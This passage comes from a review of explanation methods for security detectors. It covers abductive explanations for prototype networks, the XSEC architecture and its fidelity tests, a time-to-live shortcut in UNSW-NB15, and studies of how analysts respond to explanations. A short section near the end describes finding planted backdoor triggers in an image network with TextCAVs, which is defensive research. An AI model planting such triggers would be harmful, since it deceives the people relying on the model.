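Both programs get the explanation "encrypts a file, 4.61", but the detector labels one ransomware and the other a backup tool. Adding the new program's second-best match, "adds a file to an archive" with 3.26, is not enough to determine its label. Each of the two hidden scores could be anything from 0 to 3.26, so the ransomware total could be as low as 4.61 and the backup tool total as high as 6.52. Adding the third match, "deletes backup copies" with 2.60, fixes the ransomware total at 7.21. The one remaining score can be at most 2.60, so the backup tool total cannot exceed 5.86, and three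 of the four matches are enough to determine the label.

Soria and colleagues call such a guaranteed set of statements an abductive latent explanation. "Latent" refers to the internal space, and "abductive" means that the stated conditions are sufficient for the prediction. Let $E$ be the set of prototypes shown, $s_j$ the similarities of the input and $c$ the predicted class. For explanations built from the best matches, the condition is that every list of similarities $a$ with

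$$a_j=s_j\ \text{ for } j\in E,\qquad 0\le a_j\le \min_{i\in E}s_i\ \text{ for } j\notin E$$

also leads to class $c$. To check this, the method takes each rival class in turn and sets the hidden similarities to the values that favour it most. If class $c$ still wins every time, the explanation is complete. If not, the method adds the next-best match and tries again.

Soria and colleagues tested ProtoPNets on seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class at the start of training. The table shows the average number of matches needed for five of the datasets.

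| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Matches needed, correct predictions | Matches needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On the bird pictures, a correct prediction needed 217 matches on average, more than any analyst would read for a single alert. The digits were the only case where ten matches were enough on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all explanations of the original kind are misleading for these models.

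They also tried to shorten the lists with geometry, using known distances to limit unknown ones. If function A lies 0.10 from "encrypts a file", and that prototype lies 0.22 from "adds a file to an archive", then A must be at least 0.12 from the second prototype. With this method, correct predictions on CIFAR-10 needed only 6.6 statements on average, each about one patch and one prototype. But on the birds, correct predictions needed 671 statements, and wrong ones needed all 98,000 possible pairs.

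These numbers are partly due to the strictness of the guarantee, which covers every combination of hidden similarities within the limits, including combinations that no real picture or program would produce. A shorter list might be enough for every input a detector receives in practice, but nobody could prove that it was. A malware detector with two classes and a few dozen prototypes might need far fewer matches than a network for 200 species, but Soria and colleagues tested only images.

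The length of the list of matches may be more useful than the matches themselves. Wrong predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones on every dataset in the table where the model made errors, and Soria and colleagues suggest using the length as a sign of uncertainty. A SOC interface could show the best three matches and add a warning if the label depends on hundreds more. The guarantee covers only the step from similarities to label. If a prototype taken to mean "encrypts a file" actually responds to traces of a compiler, a complete list of matches will contain the same mistake.

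## XSEC, a prototype network for security data

Most of what researchers know about the weaknesses of prototype networks comes from work on photographs. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a prototype network for security data, with tests on PDF files, phishing pages, Windows malware and network traffic. Like ProtoPNet, XSEC classifies an input by its similarity to learned prototypes. But it shows the analyst a list of scored features instead of a typical case, so its explanations read like feature attribution.

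### Why image prototypes do not fit tables

ProtoPNet's filters combine neighbouring pixels and look for the same pattern all over the picture. This works because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, and a beak looks like a beak wherever it appears. A table of security features has neither property. The order of its columns is arbitrary, so a flow's duration may be next to its DNS query type, and the number 254 means different things in different columns. LEXNet could keep ProtoPNet's filters only because the packets of a flow arrive in a real order.

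Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that the counterpart of an image part in a table should be a small group of related features that a person can take in as one unit. They think tables' lack of spatial order is a main reason nobody has yet built such parts successfully, and they call for new kinds of network. XSEC is meant to learn which columns belong together.

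### How XSEC reaches a verdict

XSEC has $k$ prototypes for each class, with $k = 10$ in the main experiments. Each prototype $p_j$ has its own mask $m_j$, a list with a 1 for each feature the prototype uses and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying the input $x$ by the mask sets the unused features to zero. The team had rescaled all features to an average of zero, so the network receives the same value for a removed feature as for an average one.

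An encoder $f$ turns the masked input into a short list of numbers, $f(x\odot m_j)$. The similarity layer takes the squared distance between this list and the mask's own prototype and converts it into a similarity $s_j$ with ProtoPNet's formula. XSEC makes one comparison per prototype, whereas ProtoPNet searches every position in a picture for the best match. The last layer turns the similarities into class probabilities as ProtoPNet's does.

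Suppose a fictitious phishing detector reads five rescaled features, with three prototypes per class. A new page has the values 2 for address length, 1 for outgoing links, −1 for images, 1 for pop-ups and 2 for redirects. The encoder outputs two numbers, the sum of the first three features and the sum of the last three. A real encoder is a neural network with several layers. With $\epsilon=0.0001$ in ProtoPNet's formula, the similarities are:

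| Prototype | Features in its mask | Encoder output | Stored prototype | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing 1 | Address length, links | (3, 0) | (3, 0.2) | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Phishing 2 | Address length, pop-ups | (2, 1) | (2.3, 1) | 0.09 | 2.49 |
| Phishing 3 | Redirects | (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Benign 1 | Links, images | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.22 |
| Benign 2 | Images, pop-ups | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.69 |
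| Benign 3 | Address length, redirects | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | 13 | 0.07 |

If each similarity has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other, "phishing" scores about 6.9 and "benign" about −2.7, so the probability of phishing is above 0.999.

### Training in two phases

In the first phase, XSEC learns the masks, the encoder and the prototypes together, while the last layer keeps the fixed weights 1 and −0.5. The training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

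$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_0\mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{xe}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy, and the cluster loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ draws each example towards a prototype of its true class, as in ProtoPNet. The other three losses shape the masks:

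$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}=\sum_j\lVert m_j\odot(1-m_j)\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}=\frac{1}{Ck}\sum_j\lVert m_j\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}=\sum_{i<j}\frac{m_i\cdot m_j}{\lVert m_i\rVert\,\lVert m_j\rVert}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes. During training, a mask entry can be any number between 0 and 1. The binary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bin}}$ pushes each entry towards 0 or 1, since an entry of 0.5 adds 0.0625 to the loss and an entry of 0 or 1 adds nothing. The sparsity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spar}}$ favours masks with few features, and the mask-similarity loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ penalises masks that share features. In the example, the masks of Phishing 1 and Phishing 2 share one of their two features, which adds 0.5 to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$.

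The mask-similarity loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$, is essential because all-zero masks perfectly satisfy the binary and sparsity losses. When Shreekumar and colleagues removed $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$, the phishing model learned all-zero masks.

The second phase adjusts only the last layer's weights, in the same way as ProtoPNet's last stage. The masks and prototypes then stay the same for every input.

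### From prototypes to feature scores

To explain a verdict, XSEC takes the $n$ prototypes of the predicted class with the highest similarities, multiplies each one's mask by its similarity and adds up the results:

$$w=\sum_{i\in I}s_i\,m_i$$

The set $I$ contains the chosen prototypes, and $w$ has one score per feature. For the phishing page with $n=2$, address length appears in both masks, so it scores 3.26 + 2.49 = 5.75. Outgoing links score 3.26, pop-ups score 2.49, and images and redirects score zero.

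This explanation comes from quantities that XSEC used for the verdict, but it leaves some of them out. Redirects score zero, although Phishing 3 added 1.61 to the phishing score. The procedure also ignores the weights of the last layer. If the second phase had lowered the weight of Phishing 1 to 0.2, it would contribute only 0.65 to the verdict and Phishing 2 would contribute 2.49, yet outgoing links would still rank above pop-ups. Multiplying each similarity by its weight would fix this. Each mask also gives all its features the same score, even if the encoder depends almost entirely on one of them.

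Because the masks are fixed, explanations within a class can differ only in which masks XSEC selects and how strongly it weights them. Selecting three of ten masks allows 120 combinations.

An analyst never sees the prototypes. Even in the simple example, the stored numbers (3, 0.2) could stand for a page with a long address, one with many links or a mixture of both. Shreekumar and colleagues accept that displaying such vectors would be meaningless, so they convert the matches into feature scores. ProtoPNet avoids the problem by replacing each prototype with the encoding of part of a real training picture. XSEC has no such step, but it could replace each prototype with the encoding of the nearest training case and show that case's values for the features in the mask. An analyst could then compare the new page with that case, and the groups of features would come closer to the readable parts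 that Karolczak and Stefanowski want.

### Accuracy and false alarms

Shreekumar and colleagues compared XSEC with four other networks on five datasets of 10,000 to 20,000 samples, and held back a fifth of each for testing. They adapted ProtoPNet by running its filters along the row of features. The ordinary network is a plain feed-forward network except on the network attacks, where it is an LSTM, which reads its input as a sequence. The table gives accuracy.

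| Dataset | XSEC | Ordinary network | Convolutional network | Adapted ProtoPNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | 98.95% | 99.85% | 99.85% | 99.80% | 97.55% |
| Phishing pages | 93.85% | 96.10% | 96.45% | 96.30% | 94.40% |
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 99.45% | 99.47% | 96.85% |
| Windows malware families | 94.79% | 95.72% | 96.53% | 96.56% | 95.70% |
| Network attacks | 99.92% | 99.92% | 99.96% | 100.0% | 98.00% |

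The adapted ProtoPNet and the convolutional network were both more accurate than XSEC on all five datasets. This weakens the claim that filters made for images are unsuitable for security tables. A network with several layers can probably combine distant columns well enough to classify the data. The arbitrary column order harms the explanation more than the classification, because a highlighted run of adjacent columns has no meaning as a unit.

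XSEC's small percentage losses matter in an SOC because they can add many false alarms. On PDF files, XSEC's false positive rate was 0.70% and the ordinary network's was 0.10%, which amounts to 700 and 100 false alarms per 100,000 benign files. These rates are based on only seven false alarms and one, respectively, in about 1,000 benign test files, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Including missed malware, XSEC made 21 errors and the ordinary network made three, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. In phishing detection, XSEC would raise 7,100 false alarms per 100,000 benign pages, compared with 3,800 for the ordinary network.

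More prototypes recover much of this accuracy. XSEC reached 99.70% accuracy on PDF files with 20 per class and raised no false alarms in the test, whereas with only three it classified every PDF as malicious. But above ten prototypes, the explanations got slightly worse on PDF files and much worse on both network datasets. The choice of ten therefore gives up some accuracy for better explanations.

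### Three tests of fidelity

Shreekumar and colleagues tested the explanations by altering inputs based on the features each explanation ranked highest, then measuring how often the altered inputs got the original verdict.

- The *synthetic test* keeps the selected features and gives all others random values. The verdict should stay the same.
- The *feature augmentation test* transplants the selected features into a sample of another class. That sample should take on the original verdict.
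- The *feature deduction test* gives the selected features random values and keeps the rest. The verdict should change.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers also use "sufficiency" for tests that keep only the top features and "comprehensiveness" for tests that remove them.

In the synthetic test, XSEC did best on PDF malware, network intrusion and network attacks, and about as well as the other methods on the remaining datasets. In the feature augmentation test, it did best on network intrusion and was competitive on the other datasets. Occlusion did best in the feature deduction test, which is unsurprising because it removes features and records how the output changes, and the test measures nearly the same thing. XSEC was comparable to the other methods in that test.

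The design of XSEC helps it in the synthetic test. If the phishing page keeps its address length, links and pop-ups, Phishing 1 and Phishing 2 match exactly as well as before, whatever random values the images and redirects take. An ordinary network uses all features at once, so it lacks this protection. In the comparison with XSEC on single flows, LIME and SHAP explained a separate ordinary network. If the fidelity tests used the same arrangement, they compared models as well as explanations, as the tests of DeepWeave did.

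The feature deduction test has the opposite bias. Suppose the random values for address length, links and pop-ups are −1, 0 and −1. Phishing 1 and Phishing 2 no longer match, but the redirects still match Phishing 3. "Phishing" scores about 1.4 and "benign" about −0.3, so the verdict does not change and the explanation fails the test, even though it correctly included the two strongest matches. XSEC's mask-similarity loss makes such failures more likely because it spreads the evidence for a class over different features.

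### Inputs that no real flow would have

Random values cause a more general problem because features depend on each other. Each packet carries a time-to-live counter, and a network flow has a minimum and a maximum value for it. Copying a minimum of 254 into a flow with a maximum of 31 makes the minimum exceed the maximum. NSL-KDD, the source of the network attack data, has less obvious rules. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) explains that a rejected TCP connection in NSL-KDD must have zero bytes, because the dataset counts bytes only after the opening handshake. Random values will often break that rule.

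Altering a network flow can easily make it invalid. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attack algorithms on malicious NSL-KDD flows and checked the altered flows against protocol and value rules. Up to 80.3% were invalid, depending on the algorithm. Replacing values at random does even less to keep flows within these rules.

A detector is not trained on such inputs, so its classification of them may have little to do with the explanation. For example, a detector that classifies every impossible flow as malicious would, in the synthetic test, keep its original classification for all malicious flows and no benign ones, whether the explanation had picked the right features or random ones. Reporting results separately for each class, alongside results for randomly chosen features, would reveal this problem.

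Two studies outside security measured how far fidelity tests can err, using cases where the correct explanation was known. In *AttributionLab* (2023), tests that alter the input ranked explanation methods quite differently from the known truth when the model behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) applied four measures to explanations known to be perfect, and none produced a perfect score. Two averaged about 0.78 and 0.79, and another indicated very low fidelity.

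Retraining the model on altered inputs makes such inputs familiar to it, but *F-Fidelity* (2024) warns that information from the explanations can then leak into the retrained model and make the comparison unfair. It proposes fine-tuning the model with features hidden at random, without using any explanation. For network flows, testers could also replace linked features together, using values from one real flow, and discard altered flows that break known rules. Until someone repeats XSEC's tests with such precautions, they are moderate evidence that its top features matter to the model, and weak evidence that it explains better than its closest rivals.

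### Stability, sparsity and speed

Shreekumar and colleagues report a stability of 1.0 for XSEC on every dataset. They ran each method with two random seeds and measured the overlap between the ten highest-ranked features. XSEC has no random step after training, so the same input always gets the same explanation. Six other methods, including Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, also scored 1.0 for this reason. As in the experiments by Warnecke and colleagues, only the methods that rely on random sampling did worse, with LIME scoring between 0.116 and 0.560.

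A stability score of 1.0 doesn't guarantee that the model produced any explanation. The phishing model with masks full of zeros also had a stability of 1.0, even though it gave every feature of every page a score of zero.

It also does not cover retraining, which detectors need regularly. Subasi and colleagues found that strong correlations between features may make explanations of intrusion detectors less consistent. XSEC seems vulnerable to this problem because its sparsity loss favors using only one of several nearly identical features, and a new training run might select a different one. The analyst would then see different reasons for the same flow. Training XSEC several times and comparing the masks would show whether this happens.

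XSEC's explanations also withstood an attack better than LIME's. The attack altered phishing pages to change the explanation without changing the verdict. Explanations from before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. Some of LIME's change probably came from its own randomness, since two runs on the same unaltered page shared only 56% of their top features. Shreekumar and colleagues do not claim that XSEC would resist attacks designed specifically against it.

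XSEC ranked in the middle of the compared methods on sparsity, and SHAP concentrated its scores on fewer features than XSEC on all five datasets. Shreekumar and colleagues argue that sparsity is worthless without fidelity, which is true, but the case for XSEC then depends on the fidelity tests. They also recommend reducing the number of features before training, and for Windows malware they kept 100 of 2,381. Using 500 raised accuracy from 94.79% to 96.36% but lowered the fidelity of the explanations and made them longer, since a tenth of the features is then 50 instead of ten.

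XSEC is fast because it computes the verdict and the explanation together. It took 3.37 seconds to process the PDF test set of about 2,000 files, while Integrated Gradients took 10.86 seconds and LEMNA took 2,297. Simple gradients were faster than XSEC on every dataset. The difference between about two milliseconds per file for XSEC and five for Integrated Gradients doesn't matter to an analyst reading one alert, but LEMNA's delay of more than a second per file would add up in a system that explains every file.

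### A detector that relies on time-to-live

The most revealing results are four explanations from the network intrusion data, a version of the laboratory dataset UNSW-NB15. The feature MIN_TTL is the lowest time-to-live among a flow's packets. The sender's operating system sets each packet's time-to-live, often to 64, 128 or 255, and every router on the way lowers it by one. In this dataset, most benign flows have a MIN_TTL of 31, while malicious flows usually have higher values.

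| True class | MIN_TTL | XSEC's verdict | Top three features in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 31 | Benign | DNS query type, TCP flags, MIN_TTL |
| Malicious | 254 | Malicious | Packets of 128 to 256 bytes, incoming packets, MIN_TTL |
| Malicious | 31 | Benign | DNS query type, TCP flags, MIN_TTL |
| Benign | 254 | Malicious | Packets of 128 to 256 bytes, incoming packets, MIN_TTL |

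In all four cases, the verdict, right or wrong, agrees with the time-to-live. Flows with the same verdict also have the same top three features in the same order, as expected with fixed masks, so an analyst couldn't tell a correct alarm from a false one by the features listed. The feature values don't help much either, and those for the missed attack are inconsistent, because the published explanation gives its MIN_TTL as 0 instead of 31.

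Shreekumar and colleagues present XSEC's high ranking of MIN_TTL as a strength. For the two correctly classified flows, LIME ranked the feature 10th and 31st, and SHAP ranked it 8th and 10th. But LIME and SHAP explained a different network, which may have relied less on MIN_TTL, so their rankings don't show that XSEC's is more faithful.

Time-to-live indicates where a packet came from, but not its purpose. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection*, found that a single time-to-live feature in the original UNSW-NB15 detected attacks almost as well as all 38 features together. They could think of no reason why this would hold on a real network, suspected that the laboratory's layout was responsible, and compared the feature to a hidden label. They recommended removing all three time-to-live features. Sarhan and colleagues also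 produced the version of the data that XSEC uses, which again contains such features. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, identify a more specific cause, which is that different machines generated the benign and the malicious traffic.

XSEC's explanation may therefore be faithful. It is also useful to an engineer, because it points to a shortcut that the accuracy of 99.15% does not reveal. The engineer could confirm the shortcut by changing only the time-to-live values of some flows, as Nadeem and colleagues did with the start time. Shreekumar and colleagues do not report such a test.

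But deleting the feature would not be enough. Atif and Ali removed suspicious features in stages and tested detectors on traffic from a second network. Without the time-to-live features, the F1 on that network was 0.05. It fell to 0.03 when they removed four packet-length features as well, and rose to 0.81 only after they had also removed three features that describe TCP connections. The F1 on the original network stayed above 0.996 throughout. XSEC's explanations of the two correctly classified flows also list packet lengths further down, so the engineer would have more than one feature to investigate. But a short list for one flow cannot show how many features carry such a shortcut.

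The same explanation is much less useful to a SOC analyst, who can verify its three reasons (two incoming packets, a minimum time-to-live of 254 and a longest packet of 100 bytes) and still not know what kind of attack to look for or whether to close the alert. On a real network, harmless equipment that starts its time-to-live at 255 could trigger the same alert with the same reasons, and only someone who knew how the laboratory had generated its traffic would recognise the mistake. Shreekumar and colleagues chose and interpreted these examples themselves and did not test XSEC's explanations with analysts.

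## How analysts respond to explanations

Few of the teams behind these systems tested their explanations on analysts. Other researchers have interviewed analysts, surveyed them or timed their work to learn what they want from an explanation, whether they like or trust the one they get, and whether it improves their decisions. An analyst may ask for similar past cases and rate them as helpful, yet classify no more alerts correctly than before.

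None of these studies gave professional security analysts a concept-based or prototype-based explanation from a deep detector and then measured their decisions. The closest experiments used past alerts as precedents, used lists of features, or tested experts from other fields.

### What analysts ask for

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each. The group included front-line analysts, team leads and developers of security tools. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help.

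| Kind of explanation | Thought it would help | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 7 | 5, counted together with highlighted history |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 2 | see above |
| Similar examples | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Prediction confidence | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The participants welcomed almost every explanation, so the first column shows little difference between the four kinds. They were also judging short descriptions, such as a statement that a file resembles three known malware files. Only three participants had ever used a tool that showed similar examples.

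One participant who was sceptical of machine learning wanted to compare a verdict with a case whose answer was already known. Others would look for similar inputs that the model had classified differently, since these might reveal a mistake in the current verdict or an earlier attack that everyone had missed. One participant would restrict the examples to the last 90 to 120 days, because recent attacks are more likely to belong to the same campaign. Another preferred examples from the analyst's own environment, because examples from all environments had confused people. A network like ProtoPNet can't filter its examples in either way without retraining, because its prototypes are fixed.

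The participants also worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, and that a long one could take more time than it saves. Most still saw poor detection, especially false alarms, as a key obstacle to using machine learning, so better explanations alone would not persuade them to use it.

In *Towards XAI in the SOC* (2022), Eriksson and Grov showed ten people from one SOC two alerts for network reconnaissance and interviewed them about the alerts. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single source sends more than 50 connection requests within a second. The other came from a neural network trained on part of the UNSW-NB15 data. Participants saw the neural network's alert without an explanation and with the top three features from LIME and from SHAP.

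The participants found the rule's alert easier to understand and saw no advantage in analysis time for either kind of alert, though nobody measured the time. They also wanted some sort of example, such as a simulated attack or a case from the training data, because comparing an alert with an example is easier than imagining what the attack would look like. This directly supports prototypes, but only as something the participants said they wanted.

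One participant praised LIME and SHAP for showing features that they would never have thought of checking, but such features can be misleading. The second feature in SHAP's list was a time-to-live of 254, probably the same laboratory artifact that appeared in XSEC's explanations. An analyst who started checking time-to-live on a real network because of this explanation would be relying on a quirk of the dataset.

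The largest of these studies, *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), draws on 248 survey responses from SOC staff and interviews with 24 people: nine who sort incoming alerts, eleven who investigate incidents, and four who hunt for hidden threats or hold senior posts. Participants passed the survey on to colleagues, so people with many contacts may be over-represented.

The people Rastogi and colleagues interviewed wanted the main evidence and the next step first, along with context from their own organisation and a view of how several alerts fit together in one attack. They did not need feature scores and graphs right away. The Oslo interviews seem to contradict this, since many participants there wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME showed. This surprised Eriksson and Grov, who had planned to hide such details. The difference is probably because the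 Oslo participants were discussing two alerts in an interview, while those of Rastogi and colleagues were often describing triage under time pressure. The most senior participants in the Rastogi study also wanted to see the model's internals.

Named behaviours seem to suit these wishes better than feature lists. An analyst who sees "encrypts user files" has a reason to isolate the machine, and could use the matching ATT&CK technique to link the alert to others. But the dashboards in the survey showed feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, so it is an inference that analysts would prefer concept scores.

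### What analysts trust

Participants in the same study were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst estimated that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in almost 60% of cases. This estimate leaves out the time lost when the information is wrong. If correct information saves two minutes and wrong information wastes five, the analyst loses an average of 0.8 minutes per alert. Wrong information may also cause the analyst to miss an attack.

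Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a curve that shows trust rising and then falling as the amount of explanation increases. They drew it by sorting interview statements by the complexity of the explanation and giving each a trust score from 1 to 5. They call the curve conceptual, and it describes what people said about trust rather than how they behaved. The paper also mentions a simulated SOC in which analysts sorted ten alerts, and their average time fell from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes with explanations adapted to their role. This figure is not evidence that such explanations speed up the work, because the paper doesn't give the number of participants or describe the method.

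An expert's trust in an explanation may depend on which features it ranks highest. In *Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) ran eight attribution methods on a detector of malicious PDF files and showed each method's top ten features to one security expert with more than ten years of experience. The expert immediately said that they would use only the explanations with the average position of images at the top, such as those from Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are both gradient-based methods. They would discard any without the image-position features.

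The expert was judging plausibility. The team measured faithfulness on three security tasks, and the average scores for Occlusion (0.676) and DeepLIFT (0.667) were practically the same. But Occlusion's list for PDF files contained no image positions, so the expert would have rejected it. Integrated Gradients had the highest faithfulness score (0.777) and also pleased the expert. An explanation can therefore meet both standards, but the expert had no way of knowing when one did.

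This is one person's opinion and shouldn't carry much weight, but the expert also asked for actual examples in which a feature had helped, much as the Oslo participants did. The same team showed heatmaps of normal and manipulated images to two other experts. One saw little difference between the heatmaps, while the other saw coloured pixels concentrated in one and scattered in the other. Both criticised the explanations, and one said they needed to be validated before anyone used them to make decisions.

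### Precedents in a timed experiment

The oldest study, *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations* (Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2010), is also the closest to prototype explanations for working analysts. It tested a prototype IBM system on 18 professional analysts, all with at least three years in the job. Each analyst classified 24 real, anonymised alerts, choosing one of 11 categories and one of two priorities, with a target of two minutes per alert.

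The NIMBLE system turns an alert into a graph of the machines involved and the warnings between them. It searches past alerts for similar graphs and suggests the categories analysts assigned to those alerts. If the analyst selects a suggestion, NIMBLE can justify it by highlighting the parts of the current alert that match the past one, with darker orange for closer matches.

This is nearly pure explanation by precedent. The stored cases are real, and the justification is faithful to the suggestion because it shows the match that produced it. But it doesn't explain why a detector raised the alert. A prototype network has to explain that, and its measure of similarity might differ from the analyst's, a problem that doesn't arise here.

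The experiment varied the display (a diagram or a table) and the help (none, three suggestions, or three suggestions with justifications). An answer counted as correct if it matched the category and priority in the historical record.

- Accuracy was 31% with the diagram and 26% with the table, a difference that could be chance (p < 0.10).
- The three levels of help did not differ overall.
- Justifications raised accuracy with the diagram and lowered it with the table (p < 0.05 for this interaction).
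- Justified suggestions took longer to process than plain ones, which took longer than no suggestions.
- Analysts rated justified suggestions at 3.67 out of 5 for helpfulness and plain ones at 3.06.

The paper's abstract is more positive, stating that accuracy improved with the diagram and the recommendations. But the recommendations improved accuracy only when combined with the diagram. Analysts clearly preferred justifications to bare suggestions, but they worked more slowly with justifications and were not generally more accurate. Their ratings of the two displays didn't match their performance either. Analysts who liked the diagram more were neither faster nor more accurate with it, and confidence was high in every condition.

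The low accuracy may partly reflect how the study was run and scored. Analysts lacked information they normally have, such as timestamps and documentation of the warnings, and they had to talk aloud while working. The study scored their answers against the historical record, which may be wrong, so an analyst could lose a point for giving a better answer. This scoring also favours NIMBLE, because its suggestions come from the same kind of record.

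In half of the experiment's trials with suggestions, all three suggestions were wrong, a feature that most studies of explanations lack. Comparing these trials with the others would show whether justifications made analysts follow bad advice more often, but the published results don't include that comparison.

Most analysts were reluctant to follow a suggestion without confirming the diagnosis themselves, and they valued justifications as a second opinion. They found the similarity scores hard to interpret and wanted to know how often a suggestion had been right in the past. Several wanted to know who had handled the earlier case. They also wanted to switch the display from matching parts to differences, which is close to how CADE and DREAM explain a flagged sample. One analyst pointed out that precedents become outdated, because a warning that was a false alarm for months can become accurate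 after an update.

### Fewer features for non-experts

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement, but the participants in its user study were not analysts, and 12 of the 13 had never used an intrusion detection system. Participants classified four network alerts by type in each of three conditions.

ContextBuddy is an assistant that selects the groups of features worth looking at for a given alert. It learned to do this from simulated analysts; DREAM's developers also simulated analysts' feedback. In the first condition, the baseline, participants saw all features. In the second, they saw only ContextBuddy's selection, and in the third they could switch between the two. The baseline seems to have included SHAP explanations, since participants also rated their use of and trust in explanations there. The experiment therefore tests whether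 selecting features helps and provides little evidence about the effect of explanations.

Accuracy rose from 65.4% with all features to 86.5% with only the selected features (p = 0.008), and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. With 13 participants for each type of alert, the published percentages correspond to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Type of alert | All features | Selection only | Switching allowed |
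|---|---|---|---|
| Clear attack | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Clear benign traffic | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Uncertain, false alarm | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Uncertain, missed attack | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| All four (out of 52) | 34 | 45 | 34 |

Seven of the eleven additional correct answers were on false alarms, and the first two conditions together contained only two different false alarms, so the gain might have been much smaller with other examples. Every participant completed the third condition last, and it used its own four alerts, so fatigue or harder alerts could explain its poor result. Participants said conflicting evidence in the two views made the uncertain alerts difficult.

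Participants again did not report more trust in the explanations that made them more accurate. Their trust averaged 4.95 with the selected features and 5.23 with all features, though this small difference may be due to chance.

Novices probably welcome an assistant that hides most of the 47 or 83 features. An experienced analyst already knows which features to ignore and may need one that the assistant has hidden. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the assistant turned about 15 correct decisions into wrong ones, because the simulated analysts switched whenever the new answer came with more confidence. The team plans a study with real SOC analysts.

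### Concepts and prototypes in other fields

*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024), an Oxford thesis, reports two relevant experiments. One tested a concept method with people looking for hidden triggers in an image network, and the other tested a prototype network with sonographers.

The concept method, TextCAVs, computes a concept activation vector from a written description instead of a set of examples. Nicolson entered it in a competition whose organisers had planted triggers in a network. For example, a fork in a picture could make the network classify the picture as a cicada. For each affected class, the method listed the five concepts to which the network had become most sensitive compared with a clean network. Crowd workers read the list and chose the trigger from eight options.

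The workers were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Success ranged from 8% to 74% across the 12 triggers, and for four of them the workers did no better than guessing. In a second task, the researchers themselves looked for four secret triggers. They could test any word they thought of, and they found all four. This suggests that concepts help people more when they can follow up a suspicion than when they read a fixed list. But the researchers also knew the method well, and all four triggers were ordinary objects, which TextCAVs handles better than changes of visual style.

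That result is relevant to an engineer with hours to investigate a suspected backdoor in a malware detector, but it has little relevance to an analyst with two minutes per alert.

In the second experiment, sonographers estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images in three stages. In the last stage, they saw the estimate of a model based on ProtoPNet together with its explanation. Nicolson measured the error of their estimates, their confidence, their trust in the model and how far they relied on it. One measure of reliance is the weight of advice, usually defined as

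$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A sonographer who first estimates 140 days, sees the model's estimate of 150 and settles on 146 has given the advice a weight of 0.6. The study also distinguished between relying on the model too much, too little and appropriately, which is not possible with trust ratings or agreement alone.

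Nicolson concludes that explanations can reduce both trust and performance if they don't match how users reach their own decisions. Participants were split on whether the explanations were useful, so an average over all participants could hide a benefit for some and harm for others.

The general finding probably applies to security too, because it concerns how experts react to unfamiliar reasons. A malware analyst who looks for behaviour may distrust a correct verdict that comes with a list of packet lengths or a match between two unnamed vectors. The size of the effect doesn't carry over. Sonographers can compare two ultrasound images by eye, while comparing two functions in machine code takes much longer. Sonographers also give a number, which they can move partway towards the model's, whereas an analyst either closes an alert or escalates it. Finally, attackers may manipulate a sample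 to look like a prototype, which nobody does with ultrasound images.

In security, a mismatch between an explanation and an analyst's expectations can also be a useful warning. Lower trust is harmful only if the model's verdict deserves more trust. Nadeem and colleagues' botnet detector, for example, gave heavy weight to a flow's start time, and an analyst would have been right to distrust it for that reason.

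### How an explanation can increase agreement with a wrong verdict

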